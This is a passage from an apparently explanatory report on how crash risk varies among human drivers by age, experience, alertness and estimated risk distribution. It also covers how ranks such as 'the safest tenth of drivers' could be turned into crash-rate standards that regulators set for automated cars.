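| Events | Events per million miles | Estimated k |
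|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 58 | 1.0 |
| At-fault crashes | 48 | 0.7 |
| All near-crashes | 211 | 1.1 |
| At-fault near-crashes | 124 | 0.7 |

Drivers appear to differ more in how often they cause events than in how often they are involved in them, which makes sense because anyone can be hit by someone else. The most severe category, which includes crashes with injuries, rollovers or airbag deployment, had only about 93 crashes, too few for a useful estimate.

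A few drivers with many crashes have a large effect on these estimates. If mileage also follows a gamma distribution, choosing k to match the 64% of drivers who had no crash gives a value between 1.5 and 2. With k between 1 and 2, the riskiest fifth of drivers would have 42% to 52% of crashes in the long run if everyone drove equally far. The California estimates were 47% and 50%, so differences between drivers remain after accounting for mileage.

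Miller, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) note in *Behavior-Based Predictive Safety Analytics Phase II* that the SHRP 2 study deliberately included more young and old drivers than a random sample of the public would have. This probably makes the spread look wider than it is among all drivers. But the estimates also assume that crash rates are unrelated to mileage, and if people who drive less crash more often per mile, the real spread is wider than estimated. Some of the spread also comes from where and when people drive.

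### Can near-crashes stand in for crashes?

Most of the evidence in these studies comes from near-crashes, because crashes are too rare for a year of driving to reveal much about one person's risk. Using near-crashes is reasonable if the drivers who have the most of them also have the highest underlying crash risk. The similar values of k for crashes and near-crashes don't establish this, since the drivers with the most near-crashes could be different people from those with the most crashes.

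In *Task 3-Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) compared near-crashes with crashes in the 100-Car data. Factors that often contributed to crashes also tended to contribute to near-crashes. But adding near-crashes to the crash data consistently lowered the estimated danger of those factors. This supports using near-crashes to identify what makes driving dangerous, but not to measure how much safer one driver is than another.

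The SHRP 2 results also give reasons for caution. Engström and colleagues tried to identify drivers who had had a crash or near-crash from their age, personality, driving history and habits such as hard braking. Their models found 72% to 75% of these drivers in a test group, but when they looked only for drivers who had crashed, one model found none and the other 1.4%.

That failure does not prove that crashes are unpredictable. About 80% of the test group had no crash, so a model could be right that often by classifying everyone as crash-free. Both models nearly did this.

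Still, the researchers suggest that crashes and near-crashes may reflect different faults. Aggressive drivers may have many near-crashes because they follow closely and brake late, even while watching the road. Crashes may more often involve a driver who is looking away when something unexpected happens. If so, ranking drivers by near-crashes would overstate the risk from aggressive drivers and understate the risk from inattentive ones.

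Near-crashes are also harder to define than crashes. The 100-Car Study recorded 11 near-crashes for every crash, while SHRP 2 recorded fewer than 4, probably in part because the studies detected and classified events differently. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (2024) points out that a near-crash has no impact to measure, so its severity is hard to rate. In July 2026, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) described a test, using 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2, of whether near-crashes are a better substitute for crashes once observers have rated their severity.

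### The data that would settle the matter

The best evidence would be several years of each person's mileage, recorded by a device in the car and linked to their insurance claims. The records would need to show the type of road, the time of day and, since households share cars, who was driving. Each claim would need a date, a measure of severity and a judgment about fault.

Crashes a driver helped cause may be a better guide to that driver's risk than crashes in general. Engström and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which having any crash in one year doubled the odds of another in the next two, while having a crash the driver's own behavior contributed to quadrupled the odds of another such crash. Gebers did not find that these crashes were a better guide in California's records.

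With enough drivers, researchers could measure the crash rate of the safest ones without relying on near-crashes. From 100,000 drivers, they could pick the 10,000 who seemed safest over the first few years, then count only that group's later crashes. If each drove 10,000 miles a year, the group would cover 100 million miles a year. At one crash per million miles, it would have about 100 crashes in that time, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The true safest tenth would have an even lower rate, because no selection method would identify all of them correctly.

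Companies already hold much of the data needed to estimate drivers' risk per mile. Insurers such as Progressive and State Farm use driving data to assess risk. Lytx and SmartDrive, which sell camera systems for vehicle fleets, have recorded billions of miles and tens of thousands of crashes a year. SmartDrive also records each driver's mileage. But fleet drivers are not typical of the public, and these systems mostly save short clips around unusual events, so they capture less ordinary driving.

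The data are rarely public because they could identify people and because the companies compete on how well they predict risk. Engström and colleagues found both camera companies willing in principle to share anonymized data with academics. Their work with SmartDrive required a non-disclosure agreement, and they left the results out of their 2019 report. They noted that companies had generally developed their risk models privately, without publishing tests of how well the models work.

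Recent work has not removed this problem. Song, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a framework for risky driving scenario identification, individual risk assessment*, assessed individual drivers using naturalistic data from a European project, but risky driving scenarios are not a substitute for years of claims. Soderlund (2026), in *New report*, announced an analysis by the fleet technology company Samsara, based on its proprietary risk model, in which 10% of drivers accounted for about half of crashes. This would be strong evidence of large differences between drivers if the model ranked them before the crashes happened, but if the 10% are the drivers who turned out to have the most crashes, the figure could largely reflect luck.

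## How age, experience and alertness change a driver's risk

Risk per mile varies partly with things that are easy to observe, such as a driver's age or whether the driver has been drinking. Age and experience change slowly, while alcohol, fatigue and distraction can make a normally safe driver dangerous for a single trip.

### Crash rates by age

The AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) gives American rates for crashes of every severity, based on police reports from 2014 and 2015 and a national survey of how far people drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, gives newer rates for fatal crashes in *Fatality Facts 2024 Older people* (2026). Both sources count drivers, so a collision between two cars counts twice. Some rows of the table combine narrower age groups.

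| Driver's age | Police-reported crashes per million miles, 2014–15 | Fatal crashes per 100 million miles, 2014–15 | Fatal crashes per 100 million miles, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | 9.07 | 2.79 | 7.49 |
| 20–24 | 5.72 | 2.15 | 5.47 |
| 25–29 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 4.81 |
| 30–39 | 3.28 | 1.20 | 2.43 |
| 40–49 | 3.14 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 50–59 | 3.15 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 60–69 | 2.41 | 1.04 | 1.61 |
| 70–79 | 3.01 | 1.79 | 2.37 |
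| 80 and over | 4.32 | 3.85 | 6.24 |

The youngest drivers, aged 16 and 17, had 14.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, about six times the rate of drivers in their sixties. Risk also differs by sex, especially among young drivers. In 2022, among drivers in their twenties, men had 7.0 fatal crashes per 100 million miles and women had 3.2, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Teenagers* (2026). Among drivers over 70, women had a slightly higher rate than men.

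The two columns for fatal crashes are not directly comparable. The number of drivers in fatal crashes rose by about a quarter between the two periods, but the overall rate rose by about two thirds. Most of the remaining increase probably comes from differences between the mileage surveys, since the one IIHS used implies 1.8 trillion miles a year and the AAA Foundation's implies 2.5 trillion. The surveys differ most for young people, with one giving 43 billion miles a year for drivers aged 16 to 19 and the other 99 billion.

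It is hard to say how much more dangerous teenage drivers are. Weast, in *Teenagers*, puts their police-reported crash rate in 2022 at more than four times that of drivers aged 20 and over, while the AAA Foundation's figures give a ratio of only 2.6.

In the AAA Foundation's data, drivers of all ages had about 3.7 police-reported crashes per million miles, so those in their sixties were only 36% safer than the average driver. If everyone in an age group had the same risk, the standard deviation of risk would be about 43% of the mean. The values of k between 1 and 2 estimated from SHRP 2 imply a standard deviation of 71% to 100% of the mean. On this rough comparison, age accounts for between a fifth and a third of the variance in risk per mile, and the rest is between people of the same age.

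### Why the oldest drivers die more often

Fatal crash rates rise much faster in old age than crash rates do, largely because an older person is more likely to die in a given crash. Li, Braver and Chen (2003), in *Fragility versus excessive crash involvement as determinants of high death rates*, separated the two effects with a simple identity:

driver deaths per mile = deaths per driver in a crash × drivers in crashes per mile

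In Li and colleagues' data from 1993 to 1997, men aged 80 and over died 13 times as often per mile driven as men aged 30 to 59. They had 3.0 times as many crashes per mile and were 4.3 times as likely to die in each one. Because these two ratios multiply, Li and colleagues compared their logarithms, which attributes 57% of the excess deaths to frailty and 43% to more frequent crashes. Across the older age groups, frailty accounted for about 60% to 95% of the excess. By contrast, boys aged 16 to 19 died about four times as often per mile as men aged 30 to 59 almost entirely because they crashed more.

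*Why have fatality rates among older drivers declined?* (Cicchino, 2015) found that frailty explained more of older drivers' excess deaths in 2005–08 than it had ten years before, and *Older drivers* (Cox) reports similar results for 2016 to 2023. Meanwhile, older people's driving has become safer compared with everyone else's. *Continued trends in older driver crash involvement rates in the United States* (Cox and Cicchino, 2021) found that drivers in their seventies now have fewer police-reported crashes per mile than those aged 35 to 54.

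Deaths per crash depend on the car and the kind of crash as well as the driver's frailty. Older people tend to drive outdated cars without important safety features, as IIHS's *'Retirement vehicles' raise the risk of crash fatalities for older drivers* (2021) describes. Deaths outside the driver's own car are a better measure of the danger a driver poses to others. In the AAA Foundation's data, drivers aged 80 and over were involved in about 22% more of these deaths per mile than drivers aged 30 to 59, but fewer than drivers under 30.

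Frailty also limits how much an automated car could protect an old person, who would be just as frail when riding as when driving. If an automated car had given the men over 80 in Li and colleagues' data the same crash rate as men aged 30 to 59, the older men's death rate would still have been 4.3 times as high. A fleet with many elderly passengers could therefore have a high death rate even if it drove very well.

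### Age, experience and mileage

The age table can't show whether teenagers crash because they are young or because they are new to driving, since the two nearly always go together. In an earlier British sample, drivers' ages and their years since passing the test had a correlation of 0.9.

Maycock, Lockwood and Lester, of the British government's road research laboratory, designed a survey to separate the effects of age and experience (*The accident liability of car drivers*, 1991). They mailed 30,000 questionnaires, including 10,000 to drivers under 23 and 8,000 to people of various ages who had been driving for less than ten years, and received about 18,500 usable replies. Drivers listed every accident they had on a public road in the past three years, or since they began driving if they were under 23. Only about 11% of these accidents involved an injury.

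The researchers estimated that people forgot about 30% of their accidents for each year that passed, and corrected for this. For drivers with the same annual mileage, their simplified model makes accidents per year proportional to

exp(20/A + 2.5/(X + 2.2))

where A is age and X is years since passing the test. Both terms shrink as the driver gets older, but the second shrinks much faster at the start. The first year of experience cuts expected accidents by 30% at any age, the second by 17% and the eighth by only 3%. Getting older without gaining experience, which is possible only in the model, cuts them by 6% between 17 and 18 and 3% between 24 and 25. Over the eight years from 17 to 25, experience alone gives a 59% reduction, age alone gives 31%, and the two together give 72%.

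Age still matters a good deal for beginners. According to the formula, someone who passes the test at 36 starts with about 46% fewer expected accidents than someone who passes at 17.

Mileage had a surprisingly weak effect on accidents. In the full model, accidents per year rise with annual mileage to the power 0.279, so a person who drives twice as far has only about 21% more accidents a year, and 39% fewer per mile. The raw figures show the same pattern. Men who drove about 1,500 miles a year reported 0.119 accidents a year, or roughly 80 per million miles. Men who drove about 42,000 miles a year reported 0.260, or roughly 6 per million miles.

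Allowing for road type and darkness barely changed the result, even though the second group did a third of its driving on motorways, which are safer per mile. Maycock and colleagues suggest that frequent driving may keep skills sharp, or that people who drive badly may choose to drive less. Errors in the data could also make accidents seem to rise less with mileage than they really do. The questionnaire asked people to estimate their mileage for the last year only, while their accidents usually covered three years, so some people who reported low mileage had been driving much more when they crashed.

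If even part of this effect is real, risk per mile varies more between drivers than the SHRP 2 estimates of k suggest. The effect also complicates comparisons between groups. British women had more accidents per mile than men, but they drove about half as far. Among beginners with the same mileage, women had 35% fewer accidents, and after age 30 the difference was about 10%.

Older drivers' rates have the same problem. Older people drive less than other adults. *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers* (Rolison and Moutari, 2017) points out that they also tend to avoid highways and use more hazardous roads, such as city streets. Some of the rise in crashes per mile after 70 may therefore come from where they drive.

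The British model explained more than 80% of the variation in accident counts that was left after allowing for chance. But the survey deliberately included a far higher proportion of young and inexperienced drivers than the population does, which makes age and experience look more important than they are among all drivers. Lasting differences between people of the same age, experience and mileage may therefore matter more than the 80% figure suggests.

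### Alcohol, speed, distraction and fatigue

In the same model, driving entirely in the dark carried 2.6 times the accident risk of driving entirely by day. Poor visibility is only one possible reason, because people are also more likely to be drunk or tired at night.

Alcohol has the best official statistics of the four, though they are partly estimates. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reports in *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026) that 39,254 people died on American roads in 2024. It estimates that 30% of them died in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08%, the legal limit in most states. Only 36% of drivers in fatal crashes had a known test result, and only 8% did in Mississippi. NHTSA estimates the missing results with a statistical model developed from the known ones.

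Most of these deaths involved very drunk drivers. NHTSA estimates that 68% were in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.15% or more, nearly twice the limit. Some of the crashes would have happened even if everyone had been sober, so the 30% overstates the share of deaths caused by alcohol. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Alcohol* estimates that keeping all drivers at or above 0.08% off the roads would prevent 25% of crash deaths.

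The figures for the other three are weaker. Weast reports that excessive speed is a factor in almost a third of teenage drivers' fatal crashes, and according to NHTSA about 10% of teenage drivers in fatal crashes were distracted. Neither figure applies to drivers in general, because teenagers are not typical. Distraction is also harder to establish than speed, which tends to leave physical evidence, because a driver who was looking at a phone may deny it or may have died in the crash.

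Fatigue is harder to detect than alcohol because police have no equivalent of a breath test for it. Official statistics attribute only 1% to 2% of crashes to drowsy driving. Owens, Dingus and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of Drowsy Driving Crashes*, note that many studies suggest the true figure is much higher.

Even perfect crash reports would not show how dangerous any of these states is. Goodall points out that official records contain nothing about driving that did not end in a crash. For example, distracted drivers might make up a tenth of drivers in crashes. Distraction would then look harmless if a tenth of all driving was distracted, but very dangerous if only a hundredth was.

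### Comparing crashes with ordinary driving

The SHRP 2 recordings can fill this gap. In 2016 Thomas Dingus and colleagues at Virginia Tech published an analysis of 905 crashes from the study that caused injury or property damage. That count excludes 628 minor, low-risk events in which a tire struck something, according to the AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes*.

Trained staff watched the video from just before each crash and recorded whether the driver was impaired, distracted or making an error. They did the same for 19,732 short clips of ordinary driving, chosen at random within categories. A behavior is associated with higher risk if it appears more often before crashes than in the ordinary clips.

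The researchers expressed that risk as an odds ratio, which compares a behavior with "model driving":

odds ratio = (share of crashes with the behavior ÷ share of ordinary driving with it) ÷ (share of crashes during model driving ÷ share of ordinary driving that is model driving)

In slides from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI), model driving means alert, attentive and sober driving. Comparing texting with all other driving would make texting look safer than it is, because some of the other drivers would be drunk or half asleep.

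Distraction had an odds ratio of 2, and driving well above the speed limit had one of about 13, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016). Some behaviors that people consider dangerous, such as applying makeup and following too closely, rarely or never appeared in the crashes. That doesn't show they are safe, because 905 crashes are too few to judge the risk of something drivers seldom do.

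### How much safer is the model driver?

Goodall used these results to estimate the crash rate of model driving. The researchers reported that 12.3% of the crashes happened during model driving, but Goodall also needed to know how much ordinary driving was model driving, and inferred it from the figures for distraction. Distraction was present in 68.3% of the crashes and 51.93% of the ordinary clips. If b is the share of ordinary driving that was model driving, then

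2 = (0.683 ÷ 0.5193) ÷ (0.123 ÷ b)

which gives b = 0.187. Model driving would then make up 18.7% of driving and 12.3% of crashes, so driving in general is about 1.5 times as risky as model driving.

Goodall took the crash rate for all driving, 20.2 crashes per million miles, from *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2016). That rate is adjusted to match the ages of drivers nationally. Dividing it by 1.5 gives 13.5 for the model driver, which is 33% lower. Most of the crashes in the 20.2 figure are minor, since it is more than five times the police-reported rate in the AAA Foundation's data.

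The same method gives a crash rate for drivers who avoid only some of the risky behavior:

| Driving | Crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 20.2 | – |
| Sober | 20.1 | 0.5% |
| Rested | 20.1 | 0.6% |
| Unimpaired | 19.5 | 3% |
| Cautious | 14.8 | 27% |
| Attentive | 13.5 | 33% |
| Model driving | 13.5 | 33% |

The last two rows are suspiciously close. If they are right, someone who is drunk, tired or speeding, but not distracted, crashes about as often as a model driver. That is hard to believe when driving well above the speed limit multiplies risk by 13. The problem is probably the inferred 18.7%, because the published odds ratio may not have been calculated from exactly the same crashes and clips as the two percentages.

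The raw shares of driving and crashes give a range for the model driver's crash rate that does not depend on the odds ratio. Undistracted driving made up 48.1% of ordinary driving and 31.7% of crashes, so its crash rate was 34% below the average. Model driving should be at least that safe. All model driving was undistracted, so it made up at most 48.1% of ordinary driving. Since it accounted for 12.3% of crashes, its crash rate would be at most 74% below the average. The model driver would therefore have between about 5 and 13 crashes per million miles, and Goodall's figure is at the cautious end of that range.

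Other problems with the data bias the results in opposite directions. Staff could not see mind-wandering, so they counted some inattentive people as model drivers, which makes model driving look more dangerous than it is. But the label also excluded moments with a visible mistake, so when a sober, attentive person misjudges a gap and crashes, the crash is not counted as model driving. This makes model driving look safer than it is.

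The comparison also mixes the effects of a driver's state, such as being distracted, with differences between drivers. If reckless drivers use their phones more, some of the extra risk during phone use comes from their recklessness and would remain if they put the phone away.

### Why sobriety matters more for deaths

It may seem odd that sober driving has almost the same crash rate as all driving when alcohol figures in 30% of deaths. If a state accounts for a share c of crashes and a share b of driving, then driving outside that state has a crash rate lower than the average by

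(c − b) / (1 − b)

This gives the 34% above for distraction, which is common both in crashes and in ordinary driving. For alcohol, Goodall's figures imply that c was only about half a percentage point higher than b. Drunk driving is dangerous but rare, and most of the recorded crashes were minor ones that sober people often have too. People who agreed to have cameras in their cars may also have driven drunk less often than others.

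In fatal crashes, however, NHTSA estimates that 20% of drivers are alcohol-impaired. If drunk driving makes up 1% of all driving (an assumption, but any small number gives a similar answer), the formula gives a sober driver a fatal crash rate about 19% lower than the average. If everyone were sober, the reduction would be larger (25%, according to IIHS), because sober drivers would also stop being hit by drunk ones.

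No comparable study has sampled fatal crashes and ordinary driving together, so any figure for the model driver's fatal crash rate is rough. If attention, rest and caution reduce a sober driver's fatal crashes by a third, as Goodall found for mostly minor crashes, one model driver in ordinary traffic would have about 46% fewer fatal crashes than the average driver. If everyone drove that way, the reduction would be 50%.

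The second step is less certain. If attention, rest and caution prevented a tenth of the deaths that remained without drunk drivers, the total reduction would be about a third. If they prevented half, it would be over 60%. The higher figures are plausible because speeding makes crashes both more frequent and more severe. A total reduction of around half is a reasonable central estimate, so the model driver probably has a larger advantage in fatal crashes than in minor ones.

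### A kind of person and a state

The safest age groups are safer partly because they drive while impaired less often. Among drivers who died in crashes in 2024, IIHS estimates that 38% of those aged 16 to 59 were over the alcohol limit, compared with 23% of those in their sixties and 10% of those aged 70 and over. Younger drivers can also choose to drive sober, so this part of the difference is not due to age itself.

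The same circumstances can also be more dangerous for one driver than another. Weast cites research in which drivers aged 16 to 20 with a blood alcohol concentration just over the limit were 32 times as likely to die in a single-vehicle crash as sober drivers of the same age. Older drivers with the same concentration are far less likely to crash. Passengers raise the crash risk of teenagers and lower it for drivers aged 30 and over. In Goodall's table, driving with a child in the rear seat had half the crash rate of model driving, although parents and the trips they make with children may already be unusually safe.

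Drivers in their sixties have 36% fewer police-reported crashes than average, and model driving has 33% fewer crashes, mostly minor. If the advantages of age and alertness were independent, an alert driver in their sixties would have 57% fewer crashes than the average driver. The real reduction is probably smaller because the two advantages overlap: people in their sixties already drive sober more often than most.

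What makes someone one of the safest drivers is therefore partly age and experience, as with a person in their sixties who has decades of practice, and partly being alert and attentive. Almost anyone can be, although people in the SHRP 2 clips were distracted for more than half of their driving. Ranking drivers by safety averages each person's good and bad moments, so even the safest tenth sometimes drive while tired or distracted. The legal standard of a careful driver excludes those moments but requires only ordinary skill.

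## Turning "safer than the safest drivers" into a crash rate

A regulator who wanted automated cars to match the safest tenth of drivers would have to convert that rank into a crash rate. In 2021 Goodall found no public data on crash rates by drivers' rank. The gamma model can provide this rate, because a value for k determines the share of drivers below any level of underlying risk.

### From a rank to a rate

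Set the average driver's risk to 1, so that 0.5 means half the average. The share of drivers with a risk below r is then

share below r = [k^k / Γ(k)] × ∫₀^r x^(k−1) e^(−kx) dx

When k is 1, this reduces to 1 − e^(−r), so the safest tenth of drivers have risks below 0.105. For other values of k, a spreadsheet's gamma function gives the answer. The main figures in the table use k = 1.40, which Ferreira estimated from six years of California records. The last two columns use 1.1 and 1.6, the lowest and highest values he got from parts of those records. Weber's larger California sample gave 1.14, near the bottom of that range.

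| Driver | Risk (average = 1) | Fewer crashes than average | Years per reported crash | Risk if k = 1.1 | Risk if k = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | – | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 0.77 | 23% | 16 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Edge of the safest tenth | 0.18 | 82% | 68 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Edge of the safest hundredth | 0.03 | 97% | 380 | 0.015 | 0.045 |

In this model, about 61% of drivers are safer than the average driver, and the share is nearly the same for the other two values of k. A car that only matched the average would therefore be more dangerous than about six drivers in ten. To match the median driver, a car would have to crash modestly less often than the average driver, but to match the safest tenth, it would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average driver.

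The table gives the risk of the least safe driver in each group. Drivers in the safest tenth have an average risk of 0.10, and together they have only 1% of all crashes. A rule requiring cars to be "as safe as the safest tenth" would therefore have to specify whether it means 82% fewer crashes than average, which matches the least safe driver in that group, or 90% fewer, which matches the group's average.

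A rule for cars would also need a rate per mile. The AAA Foundation's figures gave an average of about 3.7 police-reported crashes per million miles. If risk per mile varied among drivers in the same way as risk per year, the median driver would have 2.9 crashes per million miles, the safest tenth of drivers would each have at most 0.66, and the safest hundredth at most 0.12.

A fleet could be tested against rates this low. With the method RAND used for deaths, 4.5 million miles without a police-reported crash would show with 95% confidence that a system met the safest-tenth rate. Showing the same for the safest-hundredth rate would take about 26 million crash-free miles. A fleet that had some crashes would need to drive further.

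### From a rate to a rank

The same formula shows where a car with a known crash rate would rank among drivers. Two rows of the next table correspond to results for Waymo's driverless cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that these cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes involving an injury.

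| Fewer crashes than average | Drivers the car outranks, k = 1.1 | k = 1.40 | k = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| 20% | 46% | 49% | 50% |
| 33% | 53% | 56% | 58% |
| 50% | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| 68% | 75% | 80% | 82% |
| 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| 90% | 92% | 95% | 97% |

A car that is 20% safer than average is only about as safe as the median driver, and a third of drivers are still safer than a car that is twice as safe as average. The 33% row is Goodall's estimate for the model driver, who would be safer than only 56% of drivers on these figures. That seems low, but Goodall's estimate is at the cautious end of the range consistent with the data and covers mostly minor crashes.

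The ranks of roughly 80% and 90% for Waymo's results are based on the assumptions that drivers in its cities differ in crash risk as much as Californians did in the 1960s, and that injury crashes are spread among drivers in the same way as all reported crashes. If injury crashes are more concentrated among risky drivers, k is smaller for injury crashes, and a car with an 82% reduction would be safer than a smaller share of drivers.

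### Why these figures are only illustrations

These tables illustrate the crash rate that a given safety rank might require, but they don't measure it. Ferreira's records run from 1959 to 1968, when cars and roads were much more dangerous, and include only crashes with an injury or more than $100 of damage.

They also give risk per driver per year, not per mile. If the average driver covers 10,000 miles a year, someone with an average crash rate per mile who drives only 1,000 miles has a yearly risk 0.1 times the average, well inside the safest tenth of drivers. An automated car that drove the same way all day would have a higher yearly risk than that person because it would cover more miles.

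Another problem is that the records include crashes caused by other people. Ferreira noted that about three quarters of car accidents involve two or more drivers, and even a perfect driver can't prevent all of them. In the SHRP 2 recordings described earlier, drivers had about 58 crashes per million miles and were at fault in about 48. If every driver had the same risk of the other 10, no driver's total risk could be below 0.17 times the average, so the safest 1% could not be at 0.03.

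Good drivers avoid some of the crashes that other people's mistakes would cause, so 0.17 is not a strict minimum. But SHRP 2 counted many minor single-car crashes, and the share caused by someone else is probably higher among reported crashes. The gamma curve has no minimum above zero, so it probably makes the safest drivers in ordinary traffic look safer than they are.

### How much depends on the curve

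The choice of curve matters even more than the value of k. Denuit and Lambert (2001), in *Smoothed NPML Estimation of the Risk Distribution Underlying Bonus-Malus Systems*, fitted several curves to one year of claims on 112,031 car insurance policies from 1995. (A bonus-malus system raises a customer's premium after a claim and lowers it after claim-free years.) The table shows what three of those curves imply about the safest tenth.

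| Curve | Risk at the edge of the safest tenth (average = 1) | Drivers outranked by a car with 82% fewer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.10 | 83% |
| Two classes of driver | 0.73 | 100% |
| Three classes of driver | about 0 | 66% |

In the two-class version, 93% of drivers have 0.73 times the average risk and the rest are far more dangerous, so a car 28% safer than average would be safer than every driver. In the three-class version, 34% of drivers have almost no risk, so a car could match the safest tenth only by almost never crashing. All three curves pass the usual statistical test of fit, though the gamma curve passes by a smaller margin.

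These curves show two or three kinds of driver because of how they were estimated, and few people would believe that drivers really come in exactly two or three kinds. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution and finds the shape that makes the observed claims most likely. The result is always a small number of classes, at most about half the largest number of claims on any policy. Hardly anyone makes more than a few claims in a year, so the method can't produce a more detailed picture.

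*Using Mixed Poisson Processes in Connection with Bonus-Malus Systems* (Walhin and Paris, 1999) applied this method to 119,853 policies and found three classes of drivers, with the safest 56% all at 0.35 times the average claim rate. On that curve, the safest tenth and the safest half have the same risk. A car with 64% fewer claims than average would be safer than 44% of drivers, and one with 66% fewer would be safer than all of them. Walhin and Paris concluded that insurers should not use such curves to set premiums, because the premiums would jump in the same way.

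Claims data are much better at showing the average risk of everyone with the same record. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes* explains how to estimate this without choosing a curve. For a driver with risk λ whose crashes follow a Poisson distribution,

λ × P(n crashes) = (n + 1) × P(n + 1 crashes)

Averaging both sides over all drivers gives a rule that needs only the counts:

expected crashes in the next period, after n in this one = (n + 1) × (drivers with n + 1 crashes) / (drivers with n crashes)

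In Ferreira's sample, 5,147 drivers had no crashes in six years and 1,849 had one. The drivers with no crashes could therefore expect 1,849 / 5,147 = 0.36 crashes each in the next six years, 27% fewer than the average of 0.49. The gamma model gave 26%, so the choice of curve hardly affects the estimate.

The gamma curve can give a good group average even when it fits the data badly. Using 9,461 policies, *Empirical Bayes* estimates 0.168 claims a year for claim-free customers without assuming a curve, and 0.164 with the gamma curve. Denuit and Lambert tested the gamma curve on the same policies and rejected it. The class-based curve they preferred puts 42% of customers at almost zero risk, which the gamma curve does not.

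### Why the safest driver has no measurable rate

The single safest driver's crash rate can't be measured in practice, because that person crashes too rarely. Even a driver at the edge of the safest tenth has a reported crash only about once every 68 years. Estimating a rate to within about 20% takes around 100 crashes, so measuring this driver's rate would take about 6,800 years, and measuring the safest driver's would take even longer.

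The gamma curve does not give a usable figure either, because it extends down to a crash rate of zero. With k at 1.40, the safest of 1,000 drivers would have about one reported crash in 2,000 years, and the safest of a million about one in 280,000 years. The required rate would therefore depend mostly on how many people had licenses.

Many drivers tie for the best crash record. After six years, 66% of Ferreira's drivers had no reported crash. Even the median driver therefore had a crash rate of zero, and a car would have to never crash to match it. Driving studies that count minor crashes have the same problem. Goodall cites 1,148 crashes among 3,546 SHRP 2 participants, so at least two thirds of them had none.

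Longer records would not solve this within a human lifetime. In the gamma model with Ferreira's estimates, the share of drivers with clean records would take 71 years to fall below 10% and 440 years to fall below 1%. This is why Goodall warns that a system held to the 99th percentile "might never be permitted to crash".

Requiring a perfect record would be especially unreasonable for a fleet, because a fleet drives much further than any person. Waymo equates its 270 million driverless miles with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving. A driver who just makes it into the safest 1% has about an 86% chance of driving for 60 years without a reported crash. A fleet with the same risk would have about 47 reported crashes over 300 such lifetimes.

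The fleet drives too much to have a perfect record, but that much driving also makes its crash rate easy to measure. Waymo's figures imply about 180 injury crashes over those miles, enough to estimate its injury crash rate to within about 15%.

### Which kind of rank can serve as a rule

A regulator can base a rule for automated cars on a rank of drivers by estimated underlying risk, if it converts the rank into a crash rate before testing any cars. It would have to choose the type of crash, the roads and the curve, and publish the resulting rate. A rank based on crash records can't serve as a rule, because most ranks would require a crash rate of zero and the required rate would depend on the length of the records.

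Once that is done, the rule is a fixed multiple of the average. A car would pass if it had, for example, 82% fewer crashes than the average driver on the same roads, and "the safest tenth" would only be the reason for choosing 82%. If later data changed the estimated spread among drivers, the regulator would have to decide whether to keep the 82% or recalculate it to match the safest tenth.

A rule based on the safest hundredth of drivers would be much harder to defend than one based on the safest tenth. Even if the gamma curve is right, the required rate for the safest hundredth could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.045, a threefold range. The range for the safest tenth is 0.12 to 0.21.

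A regulator could pick out the tenth of drivers who seem safest and measure their later crash rate, as described earlier, instead of relying on a curve. The regulator would need data on how each person drives, because two thirds of drivers would have no crashes in six years of records, so crash records alone couldn't rank them.

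## The careful driver in law and in test models

Most of the rules written so far for automated cars use a competent and careful driver as the standard. No major regulator requires the cars to match a particular rank of drivers, such as the safest tenth. Because the standard sets no crash rate, someone has to decide what a competent and careful driver would do in a given situation before anyone can test a car against it.

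### Careful driving or fewer crashes

A rule can require careful driving in each situation or less harm overall, and a car can meet either requirement without the other. Suppose people in a city have 4 crashes per million miles and an automated car has 2, but a careful driver would have avoided half of the car's crashes. The car crashes half as often as people do, yet it drives worse than a careful person in some situations.

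Suppose another car always drives as a careful person would and has 3 crashes per million miles. If its rides are so cheap that people travel 50% further by car, crashes will rise from 4 to 4.5 for every million miles people used to travel.

| Rules | Main requirement | Closest bar | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission | Less harm than human driving | Average driver | Guidelines from 2017 |
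| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No unreasonable risk compared with similar human-driven transport | Average driver | In force |
| UN Regulation 157 | No more risk than with a competent and careful driver | Careful driver | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | At least the safety of a competent and careful driver | Careful driver | Adopted June 2026 |
| Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Careful driving and better road safety overall | Careful driver, plus fewer crashes | Safety principles due in Parliament in 2027 |
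| China's GB 44721-2026 | The level of a qualified and attentive driver | Careful driver | In force from July 2027 |
| US federal law | No defect that creates an unreasonable risk | None stated | In force |

### Germany and the European Union

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry made a positive risk balance a condition of licensing. This means automated cars must be safer than the average human driver, but by no minimum margin. The commission also said that those who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice people who are not involved, a limit that a comparison of average risk doesn't cover.

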